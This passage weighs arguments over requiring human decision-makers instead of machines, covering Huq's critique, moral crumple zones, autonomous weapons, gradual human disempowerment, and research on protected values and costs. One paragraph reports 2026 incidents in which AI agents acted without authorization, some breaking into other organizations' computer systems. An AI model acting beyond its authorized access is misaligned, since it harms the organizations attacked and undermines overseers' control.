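Some objections to machine decisions would remain even if the machine were accurate. Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024) argue in *The Technology of Outrage* that someone who might ruin another person's life can feel guilty about a careless mistake, and so has a motive to think longer before deciding. A machine has no such motive. They think it is dehumanizing for a machine to tell people what they are worth. They also imagine a bank whose computer refuses a loan while the loan officer claims to be powerless, which leaves the applicant with nobody to persuade. Solove and Matsumi (2023)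 argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that human flaws are not enough to justify using machines, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

*A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), by Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, is the most thorough case against such a right. Huq begins by asking what the right could mean. People choose a machine's training data and goal, so every automated decision already involves some human judgment. The right therefore has to mean that a person steps in after the machine has assessed someone.

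Huq argues that this person will often make things worse. His main example is a 2005 Supreme Court ruling that turned the federal sentencing guidelines, a simple paper-based algorithm, from binding rules into advice. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq concedes that differences between judges don't prove that any sentence was wrong, but he also cites studies in which probation officers made predictions less accurate by overriding risk scores.

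Huq doubts that a right to appeal only against refusals is safer, because people whose claims the machine rightly refused will appeal too, and wealth or education may determine who appeals. Suppose that a machine refuses 10,000 claims, 500 of them wrongly. Of the people it wrongly refused, 60% appeal, and a human reviewer corrects 70% of those cases, or 210. Of the people it rightly refused, 20% appeal, and the reviewer mistakenly pays 10% of them, or 190. After 2,200 appeals, there are only 20 fewer errors. If poverty or illness halved the number of deserving people who appealed, the reviewer would correct only 105 cases, and appeals would add 85 errors overall.

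Even then, the appeals would do more good than harm if a wrongful refusal were three times as bad as a wrongful payment. Huq is right that wrongful payments do harm, since the money could have gone to someone who needed it. But wrongly denying someone housing probably harms that person more than one undeserved grant harms a housing program.

He would rather test and repair the whole system, and he warns that correcting individual cases can delay a general repair. But appeals can also reveal that a system needs repair. Complaints from families led Britain's tax authority to restore the payroll check it had dropped from its child benefit scheme.

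Huq also questions whether a human's decision is more dignified than a machine's. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, a stranger may sum up a person's failings in minutes, in public and perhaps with prejudice. Some people would rather deal with a machine that doesn't judge them. Governments also don't always give reasons for their decisions. The US Supreme Court usually doesn't explain why it declines to hear a case. Cary Coglianese, a law professor, endorses Huq's view in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* and suggests that people may one day demand a right to a machine's decision instead.

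These replies work best when the decision is a prediction. Huq recommends machines only for frequent decisions with plenty of past data, such as those about bail and welfare, and thinks machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical component. Where machines are suitable, he proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which requires that the system not rely on flawed data and that it respect due process, privacy and equality.

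But welfare decisions can also raise ethical questions, such as what counts as a good excuse for missing an appointment. A claimant who wants to argue about that needs someone who can follow the argument. Today's language models can respond to an argument, unlike the predictive tools Huq had in mind, but they still can't take responsibility for the answer.

### Blame when no person decided

The English lawyer Edward Thurlow complained in the 1700s that corporations have no body to punish and no soul to condemn, and Bridewell and colleagues apply his complaint to AI. Punishing software is pointless, but somebody chose to use it, and after Robodebt a royal commission could identify the ministers and officials who had gone ahead with the scheme despite legal warnings. Assigning blame is harder when a harmful decision results from the work of many programmers, managers and suppliers, none of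 whom did anything obviously wrong. Requiring a human reviewer seems to solve the problem, because every decision can then be traced to a named person.

AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for AI to draft rulings on unemployment benefits. The software would read hearing transcripts and evidence, then recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. At least one human referee would review and sign each recommendation. The aim was to cut the process from three hours to five minutes. A referee who disagreed would have to revise the document, and the agency would investigate the discrepancy. The referee would be answerable for the decision but would have little chance to make it, because five minutes is hardly enough to read a hearing transcript and agreeing would be less trouble than disagreeing.

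In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they could barely control, which protects the technology.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made mistakes, but managers had cut corners on valve tests, and the plant's designers had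 not given the operators the indicator they needed.

Elish found a similar pattern when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators then reported that the software had failed to recognize the pedestrian, and that the car's own automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver had been looking down before the crash and bore some blame, but her job was to watch a machine for hours and react within seconds, which research on pilots has long shown people do badly. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

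The operator isn't always the one blamed. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The cause was a software error, and victims sued the manufacturer. Elish points out that patients' reports of pain were the technicians' only sign of a malfunction, and that months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard of the accidents.

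Legislators can also decide in advance who will be responsible. According to AutoVision News' *The Moral Crumple Zone*, Philip Koopman wants the law to give a car's computer the same duty of care as a human driver whenever the computer is steering, and to hold the manufacturer accountable if the computer breaches that duty. If the computer handed control back, the person would have ten seconds before the duty passed to them. Victims would have someone to sue, and a manufacturer that had to pay could also fix the software.

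A payment might not satisfy a bereaved family that wants a particular person to answer for a death. A reviewer who had the time and authority to decide differently could answer for it. But Tech Policy Press's *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* notes that the European right comes with no guidance on judging the quality of a human review, so a reviewer like Nevada's referee might meet that right's requirements.

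### Dignity and the decision to kill

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that autonomous weapons could eventually kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so its designers can make it hold fire until it has identified its target. It also won't act out of fear or revenge. Arkin cited a US military survey of troops in Iraq in which about a tenth admitted to hitting civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. He proposed using such weapons for narrow missions alongside soldiers, and supported a moratorium until they met the required standard.

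This is the four-premise argument applied to war, but there is much less evidence than for cars. As far as is publicly known, no army has released figures for civilian deaths per attack by autonomous weapons, or comparable figures for attacks controlled by humans in the same battles. Enemies also have a strong reason to deceive the weapons, for instance by disguising fighters as civilians, whereas few people on the road try to trick a robotaxi into a crash.

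Many opponents would object even if Arkin were right about the numbers. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations investigator on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people because machines have no morality and are not mortal. On this view, whoever kills a person should understand what death is and be able to decide not to kill. In 2016, the philosopher Robert Sparrow found the case for autonomous weapons in restricted settings stronger than critics had admitted, but he still defended the intuition that using them fails to respect the people they target.

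Long-range weapons make this objection hard to apply. An artillery crew that fires at map coordinates never sees the people it kills. If that is compatible with their dignity, it must be because someone judged the attack justified. An officer could make the same judgment before launching an autonomous weapon at a particular target. The objection is more convincing when a weapon chooses its own targets across a large area for weeks, because nobody will have considered each attack.

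Huq mentions a German case that raises another difficulty. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked plane in some circumstances. The court held that shooting down the plane would treat the people aboard as objects and deprive them of their rights. A human would have given the order, so dignity, as the court understood it, limits what a state may do to people regardless of who or what makes the decision.

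People who live near a battlefield have good reason to prefer the weapon that is less likely to kill them. That reason is weaker if automation makes armies attack more often. Huq, who rejects a general right to a human decision, allows that it might be right to keep a person in the loop to prevent a rapid increase in lethal drone strikes. If automated strikes killed half as many civilians each but commanders ordered three times as many, civilian deaths would rise by 50%. In that case, human deciders would save lives because they are slower and more reluctant to strike, and a full count of deaths would support keeping them.

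### One shared mistake and many separate ones

An error rate doesn't show whether mistakes are scattered or all affect the same kind of person. Suppose 1,000 officials each decide one benefit claim, with a 10% chance of getting it wrong. They will make about 100 errors, spread across all kinds of claimants. Now suppose a single model decides the same claims, and is wrong about all 50 claimants with irregular earnings and right about everyone else. It makes about half as many errors as the officials, but they all affect one group.

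| | 1,000 officials | One model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 claims | about 100 | 50 |
| Chance of an error for someone with irregular earnings | 10% | 100% |
| Errors left after every victim gets a fresh decision | about 10 | 50 |
| Errors if irregular earners become a quarter of claimants | about 100 | 250 |

The third row assumes that a different official reconsiders each mistaken decision and is right nine times out of ten, and that the same model would repeat its mistake. After appeals, the officials could therefore do less harm than a model that was twice as accurate at first, which a comparison of first decisions alone would not show.

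The example makes the officials look better than they should by assuming that their errors are independent. Real officials share manuals, training and prejudices, and Dutch officials applied the same all-or-nothing rule to childcare benefits for years. Shared errors in software can also be easier to correct. One repair to the model would remove all 50 errors, while retraining 1,000 officials would be slow and leave many of their errors in place. Waymo's recall over stopped school buses was a repair of this kind.

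A fault has to be found before it can be corrected. A random check of 60 claims has about a 95% chance of including at least one person with irregular earnings. If the fault affected only one claim in 1,000, the same chance of including an affected claim would require about 3,000 checks. A human appeal would help, as would a second model that didn't share the first one's faults, and neither requires a person to make every initial decision.

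### The cumulative loss of human influence

Shared error can show up in a single office's records, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a harm that might not show up in any office's records, because it would come from many handovers together. They think governments and economies serve people's interests, however imperfectly, partly because of voting and consumer choice, but perhaps even more because these institutions need people to work, pay taxes and fight. A government that treats its citizens badly enough may lose their cooperation, and its soldiers and police can refuse orders.

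AI could remove that dependence. If machines did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. If machines also staffed the police and army, no human would be left to refuse an order. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI for advice on what laws to pass, how to write them and even what existing law meant.

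Kulveit and colleagues stress that such a state could seem to do well, with less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient services. No AI would have to rebel. Companies and governments that kept people in charge would lose ground to competitors that didn't, and the companies that gained would use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. The team fears the loss could become permanent, because people would no longer have the leverage to reverse it.

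The formula for the cost of a requirement treats each decision separately, so it misses harms that arise only from many decisions together. Suppose, for illustration, that citizens keep their influence over a government as long as people run at least half of its 100 offices. Automating the first 50 offices does only good. Automating the 51st makes citizens lose that influence, but that office's records show only fewer errors and shorter queues.

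The evidence for the claim is mostly indirect. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens and respond to them less, though political scientists dispute how much of this is due to oil. There is better evidence that people lose skill at tasks they delegate. Elish cites research showing this in pilots, and researchers have seen it in doctors who use AI during colonoscopies. An agency that can no longer do a job without its software will struggle to take the job back. But no society has yet let machines do most of its work, so nobody knows whether the whole chain would follow.

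In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticizes this kind of scenario for including only feedback that makes things worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organize and fight back, which could slow or redirect the technology. The disputes over driverless trucks support him, since legislators in several states tried to restrict the trucks before they were common. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that people might notice the danger and still fail to stop it, because losing economic power also weakens them politically. Jedlička gives good reasons to think the outcome is not inevitable, but he doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and Kulveit and colleagues claim only a substantial risk.

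In 2026 AI companies disclosed several incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, did things they were not authorized to do. Some broke into other organizations' computer systems. These incidents show that a machine may not follow the rules people set for it. They are weaker evidence for gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if every machine followed those rules. The companies also discovered the incidents, sometimes late, and paused some of their work, so people could still intervene.

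### Authority over what machines may decide

Few of these concerns justify involving a person in every decision. A right to contest would have helped Catherine Taylor, liability law can assign blame to manufacturers, and audits can find shared errors. These remedies all depend on people keeping authority over what they delegate. The case for a human decision-maker is stronger when the question is what would be fair rather than what is likely to happen, and when the decision is about using force, where a person's ability to refuse may itself be the safeguard.

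Someone who holds this view can accept that saving lives justifies self-driving cars, provided the cars are about as safe as Waymo's appear to be. A robotaxi doesn't judge its passengers' claims or set rules for them. A city can withdraw its permission, and millions of people will still know how to drive. People would lose some influence, because the drivers who were replaced could no longer strike, and Kulveit and colleagues count strikes among the ways people steer the economy. But that is a reason to give workers other forms of bargaining power before accepting more injuries.

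The same person can resist the argument when it is applied to much of government. A benefits claimant can't switch to another agency the way a passenger who distrusts a robotaxi can take the bus. The state also writes the rules, buys the software and hears many of the complaints. Its employees can check it by objecting to an unlawful policy or refusing to carry it out. A lower error rate doesn't make up for losing that check, since an accurate machine will apply an unlawful rule in every case.

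This is no reason to keep software out of government altogether, since a program that promptly pays obvious claims does little to reduce anyone's power to object. Programs that refuse claims, impose penalties or direct the police reduce it much more.

People can use their authority badly. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Huq reports that the city did so under pressure from residents, and that it found defective pipes at a far lower rate once people made the choices instead. Defenders of human authority have to accept some mistakes like this, though they can still ask a city to publish the results and reconsider.

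Authority can also become a formality, like a five-minute review. A legislature controls very little if one AI drafts its laws, another advises it to pass them, and none of its staff can assess the drafts or the advice. To keep real control, a government would need independent auditors and enough trained people to take a task back from AI.

Keeping those people in practice need not cause many extra errors. Suppose an office decides 100,000 claims a year, and officials get 10% of them wrong while a machine gets 5% wrong. Leaving every claim to officials would cause 5,000 more errors than leaving them all to the machine. Giving officials a random 5,000 claims would cause only 250 more, and would preserve their skills and provide an up-to-date human benchmark for the machine. Claimants in that group could fairly complain that they had received the less accurate procedure, and the office could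 respond by offering them an appeal to the machine.

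## How protected values respond when people are shown the costs

People who argue that requiring human decision-makers causes deaths often expect those who treat human authority as inviolable to reconsider once they learn how many. Psychologists and economists have studied similar cases since the 1990s, mostly involving forests, endangered species, kidneys and holy land rather than machines. They found that only some people reconsider.

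### What makes a value protected

A value is protected, in Baron and Spranca's sense, if no amount of any other good can make up for losing some of it. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) explains that this causes trouble for policymakers. Suppose officials ask 1,000 people how much they would pay in taxes to save a forest, and 999 of them say $20. If the last person says the forest is worth any amount, the average is infinite, and that one answer outweighs all the others.

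Earlier experiments had suggested that protected values are rules about what a person may do, rather than judgments of outcomes. People with a protected value for forests say they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would affect neither the share price nor anyone else's behavior. They tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. Some would refuse to destroy a forest for an economic gain but would do it to prevent a loss.

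If people treat human authority as a protected value, they may not respond more strongly to a large death toll than to a small one. Describing the deaths as a loss to prevent might still make a difference, because people with protected values are most reluctant to trade them for gains.

### Taboo and tragic trade-offs

Sacred values, as Philip Tetlock describes them, are held by communities as well as individuals, and just asking people to compare one with an ordinary good can offend them. Fiske and Tetlock's *Taboo Trade-offs* gives the example of asking people what their children are worth in money, which people find morally offensive as well as difficult.

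A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary good such as money, as when a hospital lets a child die to save money. In two experiments reported in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) found that people responded to such trade-offs with moral outrage and with "cleansing", meaning efforts to reaffirm their own decency. A tragic trade-off sets one sacred value against another, as when a hospital has one liver for two dying children. Few people would think badly of a surgeon for considering which child to save.

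The same choice can often be described in more than one way. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often accept a violation of a sacred value once someone redescribes it as a tragic or routine trade-off.

The argument from lives saved relies on this kind of redescription. Suppose a hospital wants software to decide which emergency patients doctors see first, and says this would save money. Someone who thinks people must make that decision sees a choice between human authority and money, and refuses to discuss it. Then the hospital adds that staff mistakes kill 20 patients a year and that the software would prevent most of those deaths. Most people hold life sacred too, so refusing to discuss the software no longer looks like the only decent response.

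A person who is willing to discuss the trade might think hard about the 20 deaths and still want a human to decide. The redescription is also a matter of rhetoric, as Tetlock notes, so it could work just as well if the hospital had invented the number. Opponents can redescribe the choice too, by saying that the hospital is gambling with patients to cut its wage bill. Which description is accurate depends on whether the software would save lives.

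### Harm by acting and harm by not acting

Protected values are associated with omission bias, a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over equal or smaller harm caused by acting. To measure this bias, Baron and Leshner asked people, for example, whether they would start a vaccination program to stop an epidemic that would otherwise kill 1,000 children, if the vaccine itself would kill 100. They also asked for the largest number of vaccine deaths at which people would still start the program.

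Someone who cared only about the number of deaths would answer 999. Across eight such problems, different groups' average initial limits were between 40% and 51% of the harm that acting would prevent. People who held more protected values tended to set lower limits.

For people who see allowing driverless cars as an act, a limit of 40% of the harm human drivers cause amounts to counting each harm from the machine as 2.5 harms. Waymo's record on injury crashes would meet that limit, but a car only 10% safer than human drivers would not. People whose limit is zero may be missed in an average, and they would accept only a machine that never hurt anyone.

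### Asking people to think of exceptions

Baron and Leshner suspected that many protected values were careless generalizations. People may agree that all apples are red until they remember the green ones. Similarly, they may say that nothing could justify cutting down a rainforest if they haven't thought about a cure for malaria.

In the first experiment, Leshner interviewed 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or taking organs from dying patients without consent. The students said 57% of the actions were unacceptable however great the benefit. When she asked them to think of a benefit that would justify each one, they could about half the time, but they changed only about 10% of their "unacceptable" answers.

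In the third experiment, online participants found a counterexample for 34% of the protected values that the researchers challenged. They dropped 40% of the values with a counterexample and 5% of the others. This suggests that people revise a rule when they can see an exception to it. However, some participants became stricter about actions that the researchers had not challenged. The overall share of protected values fell only from 57% to 54%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

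The fourth experiment had a better design. Baron and Leshner divided 63 people into four groups and asked them for counterexamples to all eight actions, the first four, the last four, or none. In the two groups challenged on half of the actions, protected answers fell from 48% to 34% for the challenged actions and went from 46% to 47% for the unchallenged ones.

The questioning made people more flexible only about the subject it dealt with. A person who had just thought of a good reason to cut down trees was no more flexible about child labor. If attitudes toward machines work the same way, someone who comes to accept robotaxis may remain just as opposed to software that sets bail.

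The written answers help explain the change. Participants abandoned 17 of the 51 protected answers they had to reconsider. For 16 of the 34 they kept, they had named a benefit that would justify the action but still said that no benefit could. Most of the benefits they thought of were of the same kind as the loss, such as saving more species by sacrificing a few. That fits the idea that people are more willing to trade lives for lives than lives for money, although Baron and Leshner point out that their earlier questions may have suggested such trades.

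They conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". But about 70% of the protected answers in the fourth experiment didn't change when challenged, which doesn't quite support "weakly held". They thought that combining several kinds of challenge might shift a majority, but they didn't try it.

The experiments also differ from what advocates of automation have in mind. Participants had to imagine a benefit themselves. They weren't shown evidence that people were dying or told about a particular victim, so the results don't show whether vivid or well-documented deaths would persuade more people. Most participants were students, and all were giving opinions about policy. Baron and Leshner state that their results are "not relevant to the prediction or understanding of actual behavior".

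### When two protected values conflict

Their fifth experiment comes closer to a tragic trade-off. Participants imagined being president of the United States and having to cut government programs, including famine relief in Africa, cancer surgery for the poor and the enforcement of civil rights laws. The researchers then paired programs that each participant had called protected and asked them which one to cut.

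In 66% of these pairs, people thought sacrificing either program would not be immoral. They chose one program over the other, or cut some of each, about as often as they did with pairs of ordinary values. In 7% of the pairs, they said cutting either program would be wrong, which nobody said about ordinary values. Baron and Leshner used a looser definition of protected values here than in their other experiments. It included people who merely feared that one cut would lead to worse ones, which may have made the conflicts easier to settle.

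Even so, this is fair evidence that a protected value becomes negotiable when another protected value is at stake. But in 23% of the protected pairs, people said that such choices can always be avoided, about twice as often as for ordinary values. Anyone who argues from lives saved has to address this way of rejecting the trade-off.

That belief may be wishful thinking, but Baron and Leshner accept that it could also be correct. Someone who hears that people die while waiting for disability benefits can reply that the government should hire more examiners, and understaffing does seem to explain most of the recent increase in waiting times. A death count probably won't persuade this person without a good reason to think that the hiring won't happen or won't work.

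### Small risks

People with protected values were more flexible about risks than about certain harm. In the sixth experiment, 49 people acted as regulators deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. Its possible benefits ranged from cheaper farming to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. The possible harms ranged from occasional stomach aches to the extinction of several species. Baron and Leshner classed a value as protected if the participant said the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, or was unacceptable even if it did none.

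The table gives the share of cases in which people approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

| Chance of the harm | Protected value | No protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 43% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 51% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 34% |

These people responded to the odds much as others did, though from a lower starting point. Their approval was lower in every row when the benefit had only a 10% chance of happening, whereas an absolute rule against harm should have produced zeros in the middle column. But even under the best conditions offered, they refused more often than not, so the experiment is only partly encouraging for anyone who hopes to win them over with a good safety record.

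People may have treated a chance of 1 in 10 million as no chance at all. To check this, Baron and Leshner ran a seventh experiment that varied the amount of harm as well as its probability. People with protected values paid attention to both, and they accepted a 1 in 10 million chance of a single instance of harm more than half the time.

When a policy covers many decisions, small risks in each one add up to actual harm. If a machine makes 100 million decisions a year and each has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone, it will kill about ten people a year. A person who accepts the risk in each decision but calls the ten deaths absolutely unacceptable is inconsistent. Pointing this out could make them more willing to accept the deaths or less willing to accept the risk.

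### Paying people for their kidneys

Research on organ donation is closer to the argument about machines, because it concerns a real ban that many people support on moral grounds and that probably leads to deaths. Paying a kidney donor is illegal in every country except Iran. In 2018 about 95,000 Americans were waiting for a kidney, and several thousand people die each year because they can't find a donor. Opponents of payment worry that it would exploit the poor or violate human dignity.

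In *Sacred Values?*, Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2015) surveyed 3,417 US residents to test whether information would change their views on paying organ donors. Support was 52% among people who weren't given the information and 71% among those who read about the potential benefits of a regulated payment system. The effect was large, and the experiment did roughly what supporters of automation propose to do.

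In *Paying for Kidneys?* (2019), the same economists, Elias, Lacetera and Macis, then examined how much benefit people would demand before supporting payments to donors. Each of 2,666 US residents read about the kidney shortage and then considered one of eight systems for paying donors. The systems differed in the amount ($30,000 or $100,000), the form (cash or an alternative such as tax credits) and the payer (a public agency or the patient). Participants said whether they would prefer that system to the current one if it produced no extra transplants, and then if it produced each of four larger numbers, the highest being enough for every patient who needed a kidney.

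Support rose from 57% with no extra transplants to about 70% when there were enough for everyone. These averages conceal very different kinds of people:

| Pattern of answers | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| In favor at every level | 46% |
| Opposed at every level | 21% |
| Opposed at first, then in favor | 18% |
| In favor at first, then opposed | 4.5% |
| No clear pattern | 11% |

Among people who initially opposed the new system and answered consistently, a little under half changed their minds. Of those who did, nearly 40% switched at the first increase in transplants, and about 15% switched only when the system would supply everyone.

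The 21% who never switched look like people with a protected value, and they tended to reason that way elsewhere in the survey. One question described a sunken submarine in which killing one crew member would save the rest, and people who rejected that sacrifice were more likely to oppose payment at every level. Most of those who never switched also gave up money over their opinion. The researchers offered participants an extra dollar for allowing a one-dollar donation to a foundation that wants to expand compensation for donors. Only 21% of those who never switched agreed, compared with 43% of everyone else.

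Yet the share of firm opponents depended heavily on the system. It was 10% when a public agency gave donors $30,000 in noncash compensation, and 30% when the patient provided $100,000 in noncash compensation. Many people who seemed to reject payment on principle were probably objecting to a system in which rich patients could buy kidneys and poor ones could not. Having the patient pay reduced support by about 15 percentage points. The economists estimated that transplants would have to increase by about 57 percentage points to make up for that.

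This suggests that changing how a city or agency introduces a machine could win more support than citing a higher estimate of lives saved. People who object to software that denies benefits might accept it if it could approve benefits but not deny them, or if a public body ran it. The kidney evidence alone does not establish this, but it would be easy to test.

Firm opponents were also about 50% more likely than other participants to write a comment at the end of the survey. If the same thing happens in politics, public hearings will make absolute opposition look more common than it is.

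These surveys have limits. The choices in the 2019 survey were hypothetical, although the researchers told participants that they would report the results to members of Congress, and most participants thought policymakers should take their answers into account. The researchers also told participants to assume that the extra transplants would happen. In a real debate about machines, opponents can dispute the estimate of lives saved, and an estimate that people don't believe is unlikely to change their views.

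### Offers that strengthened opposition

The strongest evidence that offering benefits can make people less willing to compromise comes from the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Some researchers had concluded from laboratory experiments, where people gave way easily, that sacred values were merely "pseudosacred", meaning that people would defend them loudly but compromise if offered enough in return.

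In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this claim on people with much more at stake than American students. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its ally Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed compromise on the issues in question. The researchers used the term "absolutists" for those who rejected any trade, however much it would benefit their people. Absolutists made up 46% of the settlers and over half of the students.

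Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal:

- **The basic deal** required a painful concession in return for peace. Settlers, for example, considered giving up 99% of the West Bank and Gaza.
- **The deal with an added benefit** was the same except for something extra, such as a billion dollars a year in American aid.
- **The deal with a symbolic concession** required the other side to give up something sacred of its own. It didn't make the participants' side any better off in practical terms.

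The added benefit made people who were not absolutists less angry and less inclined to support violence, as an economist would expect. But it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence against the deal.

In some versions the extra benefit was money, so the anger is easy to understand as a response to a taboo trade-off. But in two of the experiments the benefit was a life of peace and prosperity, free from the fear of war, terrorism or the other side's violence. Absolutists still became more hostile, even though this was a promise to save lives. This is a serious problem for the theory that pointing out the deaths will turn a taboo trade-off into a tragic one.

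These values can also be secular. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), the anthropologist Scott Atran, one of the researchers, wrote that offers also backfired over Iran's right to a nuclear capability, which began as an ordinary political question. Human authority over machines could become sacred in the same way, though few defenders of driver mandates treat it as sacred now.

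There are also good reasons to expect a milder response to estimates of lives saved by machines. The settlers and refugees were reacting to a deal with an enemy over land their group regarded as its own, whereas a transport department that publishes crash statistics isn't offering anyone a bribe. The difference is smaller when the estimate comes from a company that will profit from the decision, or when the listeners belong to a group already campaigning against the company.

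Symbolic concessions had a much better effect, cutting the odds of intense anger among absolutist students by about half and the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers by about three quarters. Participants did not think deals with these concessions were more likely to succeed, so they seem to have been responding to the gesture itself.

The word "pseudosacred" therefore fits some people and not others. Even the absolutists were open to persuasion, but they responded to the other side's willingness to give up something it held sacred. A company that wants to replace human drivers may have nothing comparable to give up. It might come closest by admitting that passengers and workers would lose something of value, and by supporting a law that lets the city withdraw its permission.

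### The wording of the question

Minor changes to a questionnaire can reverse how people with protected values appear to think. In *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin gave 74 students three problems like those Baron and his colleagues use to measure omission bias. In one, a dam threatens 20 species of fish, and opening it would save them but wipe out some other species downstream.

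Half of the students answered the usual question, which asks for the largest number of species they would be willing to wipe out. The other half answered yes or no to a series of questions about whether they would open the dam to save the 20 species if this wiped out 2 species, then 6, 10, 14 and 18. Students with protected values accepted less harm than other students when asked the usual question, as in earlier research, but more harm when asked the series of questions.

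Bartels and Medin think the usual question focuses people on whether to act at all, while the series focuses them on the balance of benefit and harm. Once people with protected values consider that balance, they may care about it more than others do, because they care more about fish. Similarly, someone who hates the idea of selling a family heirloom may insist on a high price once they have decided to sell.

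This explanation is plausible, but there are others. Asking the same question five times with different numbers may suggest that a reasonable person would say yes at least once. Baron also pointed out that people who always or never accept the trade may be ignoring the numbers. The sample was also small, and the difference was not statistically reliable for the famine relief problem, the only one of the three that involved human lives.

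Poliquin reports similar evidence in *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making*, published in an undergraduate journal in 2010. When 76 adults had to say whether specific trades were acceptable, such as losing 100 jobs to save four species, they gave up 17% of their protected values. When they had to name the amount that would make a trade acceptable, they gave up only 3%. Poliquin suggests that the second task made people stricter because its instructions reminded them that they could refuse every trade.

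Moral prompts can also make people respond less to the number of lives at stake. In the 2019 kidney survey, Elias and colleagues asked a random half of the participants to rate how fair, exploitative or dignified each system was before saying whether they supported it. An increase of 10 percentage points in transplants raised support by about 2.1 points among these participants, compared with 3.1 points among the others. Of the participants who gave the ratings, 23% opposed payment at every level, compared with 19% of those who didn't.

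An advocate who asks "How many deaths is human control worth?" may therefore get a worse response than one who asks whether a city should allow a particular machine with a known safety record. A survey that asks only how many deaths human control is worth will probably overstate absolute opposition, while one that offers a series of attractive trade-offs may understate it.

### When a death count is likely to persuade

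Showing people the costs of their position is more likely to change their minds when those costs fall on something they already value highly. In *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts*, researchers told Israelis what they stood to lose if the conflict with the Palestinians continued. The information had only a partial effect, which depended on the audience. Information about a concrete threat to democracy could change the attitudes of non-religious Israelis, for whom democracy was a major political value.

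The case for letting machines decide can similarly appeal to values its opponents already hold. A union member who wants a human to decide every benefit claim may also care deeply about disabled people who die before their claims are settled. For that person, the deaths are a moral reason to reconsider the requirement. Someone who sees the requirement mainly as a defense against powerful companies may find figures on these deaths irrelevant, or may take them as more evidence of the companies' influence.

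People are also more likely to be persuaded if the proposal is narrow, because those with protected values accepted small risks more readily than large ones. A city could begin with a few robotaxis, or an agency could first let software approve only the most obvious claims. But a narrow proposal saves fewer lives, so people have less reason to make an exception for it. People who suspect that it is the first step toward removing humans altogether may also judge it by where they think it will lead. In the wheat experiment, participants cited a slippery slope in a quarter of cases.

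It is uncertain how long any change of mind would last. Baron and Leshner measured participants' values before and after a challenge within a single session, and the participants had no reason to defend their new answers to friends or colleagues. A legislator or union official who gave up an absolute position in public would have to defend the change, and might have to do so to people who hold the value sacred.

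## Whether opposition to machine decisions weakens when the costs are shown

Someone who opposes letting software decide asylum claims may hold human authority as a protected value, one they won't trade for better results, or may think the software would make bad decisions. To find out which, a pollster has to tell them that the software makes fewer mistakes than officials and see whether their answer changes.

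### Performance and principle in 940 occupations

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard ran a survey in 2025 to separate these two kinds of objection. They asked 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Each participant rated a sample of the occupations twice, first with AI as it is now and then imagining AI that did the job better than people at a lower cost. The public supported automating 30% of the occupations with current AI and 58% with the better, cheaper AI. Another 12% stayed off limits however good the AI was.

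Most Americans, then, don't think work in general must be reserved for humans. Friis and Riley conclude that resistance to AI is mostly about performance, and the near doubling of support is good evidence for this in the occupations where opinion changed. But people supported automating only 58% of occupations even with superior AI, and they ruled it out on principle in just 12%. In the remaining 30% or so, they may have worried about unemployment, doubted that the AI would be as good as promised, or liked dealing with a person.

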